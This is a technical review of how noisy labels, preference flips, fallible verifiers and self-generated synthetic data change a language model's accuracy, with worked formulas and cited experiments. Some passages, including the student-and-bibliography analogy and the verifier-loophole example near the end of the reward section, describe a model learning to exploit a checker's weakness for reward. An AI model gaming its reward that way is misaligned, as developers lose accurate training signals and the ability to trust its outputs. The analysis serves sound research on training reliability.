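# How wrong feedback and synthetic data change the accuracy of a trained model

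## Training signals, their errors and the accuracy of a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it by giving it examples or scoring its outputs. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. A training signal is whatever marks an output as right or better during this adjustment. It can be a label, a comparison of two answers, a reward, or a text to imitate.

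Some training signals are wrong. Raters misjudge answers, answer keys contain mistakes, checking programs reject correct solutions, and text written by other models repeats those models' errors. How much accuracy a model loses depends on the share of signals that are wrong, called the noise rate, and also on how the training method uses the signals and what pattern the errors follow.

### Stages of training

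Pre-training comes first and takes the most computing. The model learns to predict each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which every training stage is public. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days, about 47 of them for pre-training and two shorter, similar stages. The signal in pre-training is the text itself, so whatever comes next in a document counts as right, even if it is false.

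Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but replaces general text with pairs of a prompt and a good response. People or other models can write the responses, and the pairs are synthetic data when models write them. The larger Olmo 3 "Think" model was fine-tuned on about 2.25 million such examples, with reasoning that other models wrote. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts the common training methods into one formula, which gives every SFT example the same weight, so a wrong response counts as much as a right one.

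Training on human preferences is useful because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method for InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI. Contractors first wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then ranked outputs for the same prompt, which produced preference labels recording which of two answers a judge preferred. The team used these labels to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score, and then used reinforcement learning to make the assistant's answers score higher. Scores are usually related to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. An answer that scores one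 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so if judges tend to prefer confident wrong answers, the best-fitting scores will favour those answers too.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains a model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference model. DPO gives more weight to pairs where the model's current ranking disagrees with the label. This is sensible when the labels are right, but it also gives extra weight to a mislabelled pair that the model had ranked correctly.

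Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, something that accepts or rejects an output. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as a deterministic, rule-based check, such as comparing a final number with an answer key, though developers also use models and people in the role. Much of this work relies on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each question the model produces a group of answers, the verifier scores them, and each answer gets an "advantage":

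advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the right answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If the verifier then accepts one of the six wrong answers, that answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, and the advantage of the two right ones falls from +1.73 to +1.29. One false verdict therefore changes the advantage of every answer in the group. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *NGRPO* (2025) points out, the group contributes no learning signal.

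### Four structures of error

A random error is independent of the question and the answer, as when a rater accidentally picks the wrong answer in one comparison out of twenty. Over many examples, these mistakes favour no particular kind of answer, so they tend to cancel out and leave a weaker version of the correct signal.

A systematic error recurs on the same kind of question or answer. For example, a teacher whose key lists decimals may mark every fraction wrong, and marking more papers only repeats the mistake. Automatic checkers can also make systematic errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) describes a checker that compares answers character by character and so rejects 1/e² − 1/6 when the key has the equivalent (6 − e²)/6e².

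Errors can also be correlated across a batch. A teacher who uses the wrong answer key for one class misgrades all of that class's papers but not the next class's. Plesner and colleagues simulated such errors in programming exercises, where the reward is the share of automatic tests that a program passes. They flipped test results at a fixed rate in several patterns, from single results to every result for every answer in a group. At a 10% rate, the model Qwen3 8B ended with an average score of 0.883 when whole groups flipped and 0.852 when single results did. These averages come from only six and two training runs, respectively, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A plausible reason for a difference is that a whole-group flip leaves all the other groups intact, whereas scattered flips can change the ranking of answers within any group.

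In the remaining structure, errors depend on what the model has learned to produce. For example, a student might notice that an examiner gives full marks to any essay with a long bibliography, and start listing books he has never opened. The examiner already had this weakness, but it did no damage until a student exploited it. A noise rate measured before training can therefore badly understate the rate later in training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports a clear case in which a model's own majority vote served as the answer key. Accuracy rose at first, then the key grew steadily less accurate, and then training collapsed. Masking the wrong entries kept performance stable, which suggests that they were the main cause. (Repeated training on a model's own text can cause a related decline, known as model collapse.) *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, notes that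 a model cannot exploit a flaw if it is too weak to produce the output that triggers it.

Real errors often belong to more than one of these types. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which made the errors both systematic and fitted to the model's habits. It also matters whether a verifier accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. Youden's index, the share of right answers a verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, accounts for both kinds of error.

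### Accuracy and its measures

Accuracy about the world is the share of a model's answers that are correct when checked against a reference independent of the training signal. A model's internal state can hold more information than its answers show. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six models, before and after post-training (everything that follows pre-training), whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. When the question was whether negated statements were true, post-training instead corrected answers that several of the original models had got wrong. A fall in accuracy after an update therefore need not mean that the model has lost the information.

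Accuracy is usually measured on held-out questions, which are kept out of training, as the share the model answers correctly. This measure is reliable only if the model has not seen the questions in training and the answer key is correct. *Checking the Checkers* describes a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark, reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen model had very probably seen the benchmark before. Answer keys can also contain errors. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested models that turn questions into database queries, and used a benchmark in which 161 of the 498 original items had needed correction.

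Rare-case accuracy is accuracy on uncommon questions alone. It can fall sharply with little effect on the overall score. If 2% of a test's questions concern rare diseases and accuracy on them drops from 60% to 20%, the overall score falls by 0.8 percentage points, which is easy to dismiss as chance.

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Training can disturb calibration without affecting the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Laubrock varied the share of texts that the prompt said were AI-written. If the stated share rises from 50% to 90%, the odds that a text is AI-written rise from 1:1 to 9:1, so an ideal judge multiplies its own odds by nine. The original models adjusted their odds too little, and most post-trained models adjusted them too much. This experiment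 measures only how models use a stated base rate, which is one part of calibration.

Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Pass@1 reflects how reliably a model finds the answer, while pass@k for large k is closer to measuring whether it can find the answer at all, and one can change without the other. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved the majority answer among many attempts but not pass@k. Zhu and Kang trained a model with wholly wrong answer keys, and it did better than the original at k = 1 but up to 6.1% worse at higher k. At 40% noise, Plesner and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 0.756, against 0.814 with correct rewards, but pass@16 was the same. These results do not contradict each other, because Zhu and Kang compared their model with the untrained one, Plesner and colleagues compared theirs with a correctly trained one, and the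 tasks and errors also differed. Together, they suggest that a single value of k is a poor basis for judging how training changed a model.

### Why loss, reward and approval are not accuracy

Developers watch several other numbers during training because they are easy to measure. Validation loss measures how poorly the model predicts text kept out of training, based on the probability it gave to each actual next token. It does not measure accuracy. In an example from Rafailov and colleagues, half of all people believe a misconception. A model should be able to report that belief without asserting the misconception in half of its answers, as a faithful predictor of human text might. If the validation text comes from the same flawed source as the training text, copying the flaws lowers the loss.

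Reward measures how closely a model's answers match the training signal, including the signal's mistakes. When Zhu and Kang trained a model on answer keys built from its own earlier wrong answers, its average reward was 149% higher than with correct keys because it already tended to produce those answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Llama's reward curves on mathematics looked nearly the same at every noise rate, even though its results degraded once half or more of the labels were wrong.

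Human approval is more closely connected with accuracy, but the connection is still loose. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was trained from, 85% of the time. Truthfulness also improved on some measures. In tasks where the answer had to stay within a supplied text, InstructGPT models invented material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Yet the same training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing further pre-training updates into the process greatly reduced these losses without lowering approval ratings, so the ratings alone could not have shown which training method was better.

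### The starting model and the clean baseline

Even with a sound measure of accuracy, "less accurate" needs a second term. The starting model is the model as it was before the update. The clean baseline is the same model after the same training with the errors removed. A model trained on partly wrong signals can land below the clean baseline while still improving on the starting model; it can end up no better than the starting model; or it can end up worse. Some invented numbers:

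| Model | Held-out accuracy | Against the starting model | Against the clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | – | −20 points |
| Clean baseline | 70% | +20 points | – |
| Run A, some wrong signals | 62% | +12 points | −8 points |
| Run B, more wrong signals | 50% | 0 | −20 points |
| Run C, mostly wrong signals | 44% | −6 points | −26 points |

In run A, the model gained 12 points despite the errors, which reduced the gain by 8 points, two fifths of what was available. A researcher can truthfully call the run robust or the errors harmful, so a headline with only one of those words is close to useless.

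*Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards therefore produced a large gain over the starting model, but 7.7 points less than correct rewards did. When Zhu and Kang trained the same model with random numbers as the answer key, it finished less accurate than it had started.

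Comparing a trained model with its starting model can mislead in both directions. A starting model may score badly because it does not yet present answers in the expected form, and then almost any training raises its score. Zhu and Kang therefore added a control that rewarded only the correct format, and training on wholly wrong answers did no better than this control. Scores can also fall below the starting model's for reasons other than wrong signals. Between the DPO stage and the final version of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, the score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 37.0 to 30.9, while the score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 70.7 to 78.1. Ettinger and colleagues put the typical run-to-run variation on PopQA at under 0.2 points, so the drop is real, but nobody had deliberately added errors to the rewards. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts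 to a model's fine-tuning data, and the model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were reversed on chat messages. Correct signals can thus lower accuracy elsewhere, and only a baseline trained on correct signals can separate that loss from the loss caused by errors.

Clean baselines take a lot of work. To build one for database queries, Zhu and Kang had one person propose each correction and a second verify it, and 372 of the 600 training examples needed changing. Checking the fine-tuning set of Olmo 3 this way would take far more work, because it is nearly 4,000 times as large as that set of 600.

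## Theory: learning from wrong labels, comparisons and rewards

Researchers have studied learning from wrong labels since the 1980s. Their basic result is that a learner with enough data still finds the right answer if the errors are random and affect fewer than half of the labels. Much the same algebra applies to comparisons and rewards, but it does not hold for systematic errors.

### Random flips in labels

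*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) illustrates learning from wrong labels with a customs official learning to recognise smugglers on sight. A luggage search labels each traveller she sees as a smuggler or not, and each label is wrong with probability e, whoever the traveller is. She has to choose from a finite list of rules, one of which is right. If all the labels were correct, she could choose any rule that fits every example. Even one wrong label may mean that no rule does, so Angluin and Laird's learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

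To see why this works, take a rule that misjudges a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a label either because the rule is wrong and the label right, or because the rule is right and the label wrong:

expected disagreement = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + (1 − 2e)d

The right rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share e of the labels. Every other rule disagrees with more of them if e is below one half. At e = 0.3, the right rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a rule that misjudges one traveller in ten disagrees with 34%. With clean labels, the figures would be 0% and 10%.

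Noise therefore multiplies the gap between the two rules by 1 − 2e, shrinking it from ten points to four. The number of examples needed to tell two frequencies apart grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the data needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². Learning takes about 1.6 times as much data at a noise rate of 10%, 6.25 times at 30% and 100 times at 45%. At 50% the labels carry no information. Gentile and Helmbold (1998) proved in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples* that no algorithm can avoid this increase for many natural families of rules. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) derives the same factor even for learners that receive quantum states instead of ordinary examples.

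Angluin and Laird proved that, even for one very simple family of rules, finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can take an impractical amount of computing. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) showed that learners can usually avoid this search. A learner that relies only on statistics of large samples, such as the share of smugglers among nervous travellers, can correct those statistics for random flips. Nearly every family of rules that was efficiently learnable from clean labels could also be learned this way. The main exception is parity, where the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even, so changing one input reverses it. Language models learn by averaging over batches of examples, which is closer to Kearns's method than to a search for a rule that fits every example.

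Questions put to a language model often have more than two possible answers, which can make training more tolerant of wrong labels. If the wrong labels on a four-option question are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the right option remains the most common label until 75% of the labels are wrong. If all the wrong labels fall on one option, the limit is 50%, as it is with two options.

Unlike the customs official, who settles on one rule, a language model learns a probability for each answer. If a fifth of the answers in a fine-tuning set are wrong at random, a model that fits the set perfectly gives the right answer a probability of 80%. It is always right if it outputs its most probable answer, but it is wrong a fifth of the time if it samples answers in proportion to their probability. So random errors can damage calibration even when they don't change the ranking of answers,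 and they can also lower accuracy if the model samples.

### Errors that depend on the question

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) points out that human experts rarely make purely random errors, because they find some cases harder to label than others. A noise rate that varies between questions does no lasting damage to accuracy if it stays below one half on every question, because the right answer is then still the more likely label for each one.

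Adding raters makes the majority label more accurate when each rater is wrong less than half the time, and less accurate when each is wrong more than half the time. If each rater independently gets a question wrong with probability 40%, the majority of 11 raters is wrong about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2%. If the question instead touches on a popular misconception, so that each rater is wrong with probability 60%, the majority of 11 is wrong about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. A model trained on the raters' labels converges on what they believe, even when they are wrong.

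A low average noise rate does not guarantee that a learner will find the right rule. Angluin and Laird give a counterexample with two kinds of item, both in the set that the learner is trying to identify. The rare kind makes up 10% of items, and 60% of its labels are wrong. The common kind makes up the other 90%, and 48% of its labels are wrong. The average noise rate is therefore 49.2%, just below half. The right rule disagrees with 49.2% of labels, but a rule that leaves out the rare kind disagrees with only 47.2%. The learner therefore tends to choose the wrong rule, and more data makes this more likely.

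Angluin and Laird showed that a learner can estimate a random flip rate without any clean labels, because the lowest rate at which any rule disagrees with the labels approaches the flip rate. In the previous example, this estimate would be 47.2%, which is too low. If every rater shared a misconception, a rule that included the misconception would fit the labels perfectly and the estimate would be zero. A close fit between a model and its labels is therefore poor evidence that the labels are right.

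An adversary who chooses the errors can do more damage than random label flips. With random flips, a learner can get arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy, but with an adversary, its error essentially cannot fall below the noise rate, as *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains. Gentile and Helmbold's proof uses two rules that differ only on one rare kind of case. Suppose this case makes up 5% of examples and the adversary controls about 4.8% of all examples. The adversary replaces each example it controls with the rare case, wrongly labelled. The rare case then appears equally often with each label, so the learner cannot tell which rule is correct, however much data it has.

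Well-meaning raters can produce the same result with fewer errors. If they guess at random on the hardest 5% of yes-or-no questions and answer the rest correctly, only 2.5% of all labels are wrong. But the labels on those hard questions contain no information, so accuracy on rare cases can collapse even when the overall noise rate looks negligible.

### Flipped preferences

For preference labels, let p be the probability that a judge prefers the better of two answers under the Bradley–Terry model. If something then flips the label with probability e, the better answer wins with probability

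p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

This has the same form as the disagreement formula above. With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, it gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. The better answer still wins most of the time, so the order stays the same, but the confidence drops, and the score gap that fits these labels falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

Flipped labels shrink large score gaps the most. When a fifth of the labels flip, even the best answer can't win more than 80% of comparisons, so no measured gap can exceed 1.39. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, A leads C by about 4.39. After the flips, the three observed gaps are 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. The first two no longer add up to the third, so no single set of reward model scores can reproduce all three. A developer who knows the flip rate e can allow for the shrinkage with a corrected loss.

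The order stays correct only where the flip rate for that pair is below one half. At e = 0.6, the better answer in the example wins 42% of the time. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the same formula but let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. They argue that judges err more often when two options look alike or when the decisive detail is hard to see. They simulated such judges in robot-control tasks, with 10% to 40% of labels wrong, and tested RIME, a leading method for filtering out suspect preferences. Errors linked to large joint torques were easier to filter than uniform flips for a simulated walker, but harder for a simulated cheetah at the two highest noise rates. In most settings, a method without any filter did better than RIME, which suggests that a filter designed for random flips can do worse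 than no filter when the errors have a pattern.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, worked out how fast performance declines as the flip rate rises. Their analysis covers DPO and related methods, and measures how often the trained model ranks a new pair wrongly. It relies on some strong assumptions:

- The vectors that represent prompts inside the model form two clusters on a sphere, one for each of the two possible right answers. (Each cluster follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a bell curve.)
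- Labels flip independently of one another and with the same probability e.
- Training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value.

If the clusters are also far enough apart, then with high probability the share of wrongly ranked pairs is at most c·exp(−nγ²/(5(2 + γ))), where n is the number of dimensions of the vectors, γ measures how tight the clusters are, and c is a constant. The flip rate doesn't appear in this bound at all. It appears in the condition for the bound to hold:

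e ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)

Here N is the number of preference labels and C is another constant. As N grows, the tolerable flip rate approaches one half. Solving for N shows that the data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2e)²), apart from logarithmic factors. The noise factor 1/(1 − 2e)² is the same one that Angluin and Laird found, and looser clusters require more data. Close to e = 1/2, the error rises roughly linearly towards 50%. A plot of accuracy against noise should therefore stay nearly flat and then bend downwards. The bend should come later for tighter clusters and larger datasets.

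Im and Li found this shape when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express or reject a particular trait. Accuracy withstood more noise when the trait was "willingness to make acausal trades", where the two groups of statements were far apart inside the model, than when it was "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were closer. A smaller model separated the groups less well, and its accuracy withstood less noise. However, the theory treats each response as a single token, and ranking a pair correctly is much easier than writing a correct answer.

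Im and Li also remark that their theorem would hold if each example had its own flip probability and e were replaced by the average. This replacement is safe only if the flip probabilities are unrelated to what the examples contain. In Angluin and Laird's counterexample, the average flip probability was below one half, but the learner still chose the wrong rule.

### Rewards and Youden's index

Youden's index (J) is the share of right answers a verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that tosses a coin or accepts everything. A negative J means that the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. If a perfect verifier's verdicts flip at random with probability e, it accepts a share 1 − e of right answers and e of wrong ones, so J = 1 − 2e. Random flips narrowed the gaps between rules and between preferences by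 this same factor.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses J to analyse GRPO training with a fallible verifier. The analysis tracks w, the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly. If the verifier accepts a share a of right answers, the average reward is q = a − Jw, and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)).

Right answers earn J more than wrong ones on average. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. The effect on the model also depends on how often it gives each kind of answer, because a group that contains only one kind offers no contrast. This contributes a factor of w(1 − w). A second factor of w(1 − w) comes from the way models turn internal scores into probabilities, since a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves when the score changes. Together:

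dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

The left side is the rate at which w changes, and η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive whenever w is strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J determines whether w rises or falls. If J is positive, w falls towards 0 and the model ends up always right. If J is negative, w rises towards 1. If J is zero, w does not change systematically.

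When J is above zero, its size affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". For example, if a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.7. If the model is right half the time, the average advantage gap is then 1.41, compared with 2 for a perfect verifier, so the model learns about 70% as fast. Rad and colleagues estimate that at J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

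The claim has exceptions within the theory itself. If the model never answers a question correctly, training has no correct answers to reinforce, and w stays at 1 whatever the verifier does. A more common exception arises when developers add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model (a KL penalty), as many do. Noise then does change the end point, because training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker reward signal leaves the model closer to the reference model. According to Rad and colleagues' balance equation, if training with a perfect verifier raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 97%, training with the same penalty and a verifier with 25% errors in each direction raises it only to 89%.

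### An experiment on both sides of J = 0

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They flipped the test verdicts at random to produce different values of J, and used no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

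| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training | Against the starting model | Against the clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 points | – |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 points | −2.2 points |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 points | −4.8 points |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 points | −6.2 points |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 points | −7.4 points |
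| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 points | −20.6 points |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, but the speed does not. At the starting accuracy, the equation predicts that accuracy changes about a fifteenth as fast at J = −0.1 as with a perfect verifier. However, the model at J = −0.1 lost nearly all its accuracy in the time that the model trained with a perfect verifier gained eight points. Rad and colleagues suggest that truncated answers explain part of this difference. Their software gave no reward to answers that exceeded the length limit, and a deteriorating model may write longer answers, so J may have been lower than intended.

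The kind of error matters too. In the two rows at J = 0.3, false acceptances do more damage than false rejections. This is the opposite of what Rad and colleagues' formulas for the late stage of training predict, although they present it as support for them. In those formulas, the error shrinks as 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a right answer, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does. The main equation explains the result better. At an accuracy of 12.8%, it predicts that learning is more than twice as fast with the verifier whose only errors are false rejections. That verifier accepts so few answers that each acceptance gets more weight when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

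We don't yet know whether noise changes the accuracy a model eventually reaches. When training stopped after 1,410 steps, accuracy was lower for each lower value of J, but Rad and colleagues say that this was too few steps to show what accuracy the runs would have reached. Other tests of noisy rewards, by Zhu and Kang and by Plesner and colleagues, used different tasks and patterns of error.

### Where the assumptions fail

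Training is finite, so a slower rate means lower final accuracy unless the developer trains for more steps. The number of steps needed may be larger than the equation implies. In the equation, it grows roughly as 1/J, whereas the number of examples needed in Angluin and Laird's analysis grows as 1/J². At J = 0.1, these are factors of ten and a hundred. The equation describes the average update and leaves out chance, but a real group contains perhaps eight answers, so random variation between groups can easily hide a weak signal.

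A single J also conceals differences between questions. The following illustration uses invented numbers:

| Share of questions | J | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy in the theory's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 90% | 100% |
| 20% | −0.2 | 60% | 0% |
| All questions | 0.60 on average | 84% | 80% |

In the limit, the model's accuracy falls from 84% to 80%, while the clean baseline reaches 100%. A developer who measured J on a mixed sample would get 0.60 and wrongly expect steady improvement.

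If the verifier's errors are symmetric within each group of questions, total accuracy under the equation first rises from 84% to a peak of about 85.5% before falling toward that limit, because the model initially improves on the large group faster than it deteriorates on the small one. Total accuracy drops below 84% only after about three times as many steps as it took to reach the peak. A developer who stopped near the peak would see a modest overall gain, even though accuracy on the small group had already fallen from 60% to about 49%.

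This calculation treats each question separately, whereas a real model answers all of them with the same parameters. What the model learns on the large group might reduce errors on the small one, but bad behavior learned on the small group might also spread to the large one. The equation includes neither effect.

A verifier's error rates can change as the model's answers change. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but 95% of wrong answers that exploit a loophole. If 2% of the model's wrong answers use the loophole at the start, J starts high, at 0.78. Loophole answers earn the highest average reward, so training can make them more common. J turns negative once they make up about 94% of the wrong answers. Rad and colleagues' equation allows error rates to change over time, but their experiments kept the rates fixed.

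## Theory: training on data that a model has generated

A model trained on synthetic data can inherit errors from an earlier model, rather than from the raters, answer keys and verifiers discussed so far. If developers repeat the process, each new model adds errors of its own. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) traces the name "model collapse" for the resulting decline to a 2023 paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, whose experiments included language models. Theorists have since used the word "collapse" for different things, so results that look incompatible can both be true. One proof implies that 1% of synthetic data can do lasting damage, and another implies that one real data point per round of training can prevent collapse.

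### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

A statistician measures 100 people from a population whose heights follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. She fits a bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make her measurements most probable. She then discards the measurements, draws 100 artificial heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process.

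The heights in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the mean of the curve they came from, so the fitted variance is on average a little too small. With n samples, each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n:

expected variance after t rounds = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

For n = 100, this leaves 99% of the original variance in expectation after one round, 37% after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. The mean also drifts, because each sample average differs by a random amount from the mean of the curve it was drawn from, and these errors add up. The expected squared error of the mean exactly equals the expected variance that the curve has lost, so after 100 rounds it is 63% of the original variance, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 8 cm. If the statistician repeated the whole process many times, the median standard deviation after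 100 rounds would be a little under 4 cm. The square root of the expected variance is higher, at about 6 cm, because a minority of repetitions keep a large variance and raise the average. If she never stopped, the curve would shrink to a single height, and that height would be as random as the height of one person picked from the original population.

Here spread and accuracy are lost together, but a measure of one can mislead about the other. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) considers a case where the true mean is known and only the variance is estimated. The estimates are right on average in every round, so the expected variance never falls, yet the variance in almost every chain of refits eventually shrinks towards zero. The average doesn't fall because the variance grows enormously in a few chains, which also make the expected squared error grow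 without limit. The expected error therefore mostly reflects these rare chains.

### Why rare cases vanish first

Suppose that a model writes 1,000 texts per round and the next model learns only from them. The chance that all 1,000 texts omit a given fact is about 0.004% if the model includes it in one text in a hundred on average, and 37% if it includes it in one in a thousand. A maximum-likelihood fit gives zero probability to anything absent from its data, so a fact missing from one round's texts cannot reappear in later rounds.

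In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) study exponential families, a broad class of statistical models (including the Gaussian and Poisson distributions) in which a few averages of the data determine the fit. They prove that when such a model is repeatedly refitted to data it has generated, random variation moves these averages until they reach a value where they can no longer change, even though each refit leaves them unchanged in expectation. If the model has a separate probability for every outcome, only one outcome survives, and each outcome's chance of surviving equals its initial probability.

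Suppose a model gives the right answer to each of many questions 80% of the time, and is retrained on its own answers until only one answer per question survives. It will then always answer about 80% of the questions correctly and the other 20% incorrectly. The average accuracy of a sampled answer is still 80%, but the accuracy of the model's most probable answer falls from 100% to 80%. Pass@k for large k also falls, from nearly 100% to 80%.

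Real language models don't assign a probability of exactly zero to any token, and what they learn from one question affects their answers to others, so a lost fact could return. But a fact with a probability of one in a billion will almost never appear in a training set of ordinary size.

### Sampling error and the limits of the model

The bell-curve example contains only sampling error, which comes from learning from a finite number of data points. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists two other sources of error. A model may be unable to represent the real distribution, as when someone fits a single bell curve to a population with two peaks. Training may also fail to find the best fit the model allows.

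More samples remove neither of these errors, and the two can behave differently over time. With unlimited samples, the single bell curve loses the two peaks in the first round, but the second round reproduces the first curve exactly, so the error does not grow. A procedure that shrinks the variance by 2% each round leaves only 13% of it after 100 rounds, even with unlimited samples. Sampling error thus behaves like random error, while the error from a biased procedure behaves like systematic error. Xu and colleagues show that a substantial bias also speeds up collapse and increases the data needed to prevent it.

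Most theorems about collapse cover only sampling error. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), for example, proves that a simple language model trained only on synthetic data always collapses, but assumes that all the models it studies are unbiased.

### Replacement and accumulation

The statistician discarded her old data in every round, which is replacement. Under accumulation, she would keep the original measurements and add each new batch to them. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare the two in linear regression. They start with T examples, in each of which a linear formula with d coefficients, plus some random noise, turns input numbers into a label. They fit the formula, use the fitted version plus fresh noise to relabel the same inputs, and fit again. The expected squared error after k rounds is

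replacement: E₁ × k

accumulation: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

where E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1) is the error of the first fit and σ² is the variance of the noise. The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

When each round's generated data replaces the earlier data, its noise enters the next fit in full. If the new data is added to the earlier data instead, the batch from round k makes up only 1/k of the total, so its noise moves the fit by 1/k as much and adds 1/k² as much to the squared error.

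The same sums apply to estimating the mean of a bell curve with a known variance. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first fit's error, and includes two versions of replacement in which the synthetic dataset grows:

| Data used in each round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic data, fixed amount | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
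| Newest synthetic data, amount proportional to the round number | 2.9 | 5.2 | Unlimited |
| Newest synthetic data, amount doubling every round | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| All real and synthetic data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Training can avoid collapse even when each round's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, if the datasets grow fast enough. Xu and colleagues prove that, for unbiased estimates, the amount of data must grow faster than linearly with the round number. Doubling it each round is enough, but the tenth round then needs 512 times as much data as the first.

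These results are averages, and a single chain can improve by chance. In the example of estimating a mean with a fixed sample size, the second fit is closer to the truth than the first about 35% of the time, so one experiment in which a model improves after training on its own output is weak evidence of a general effect.

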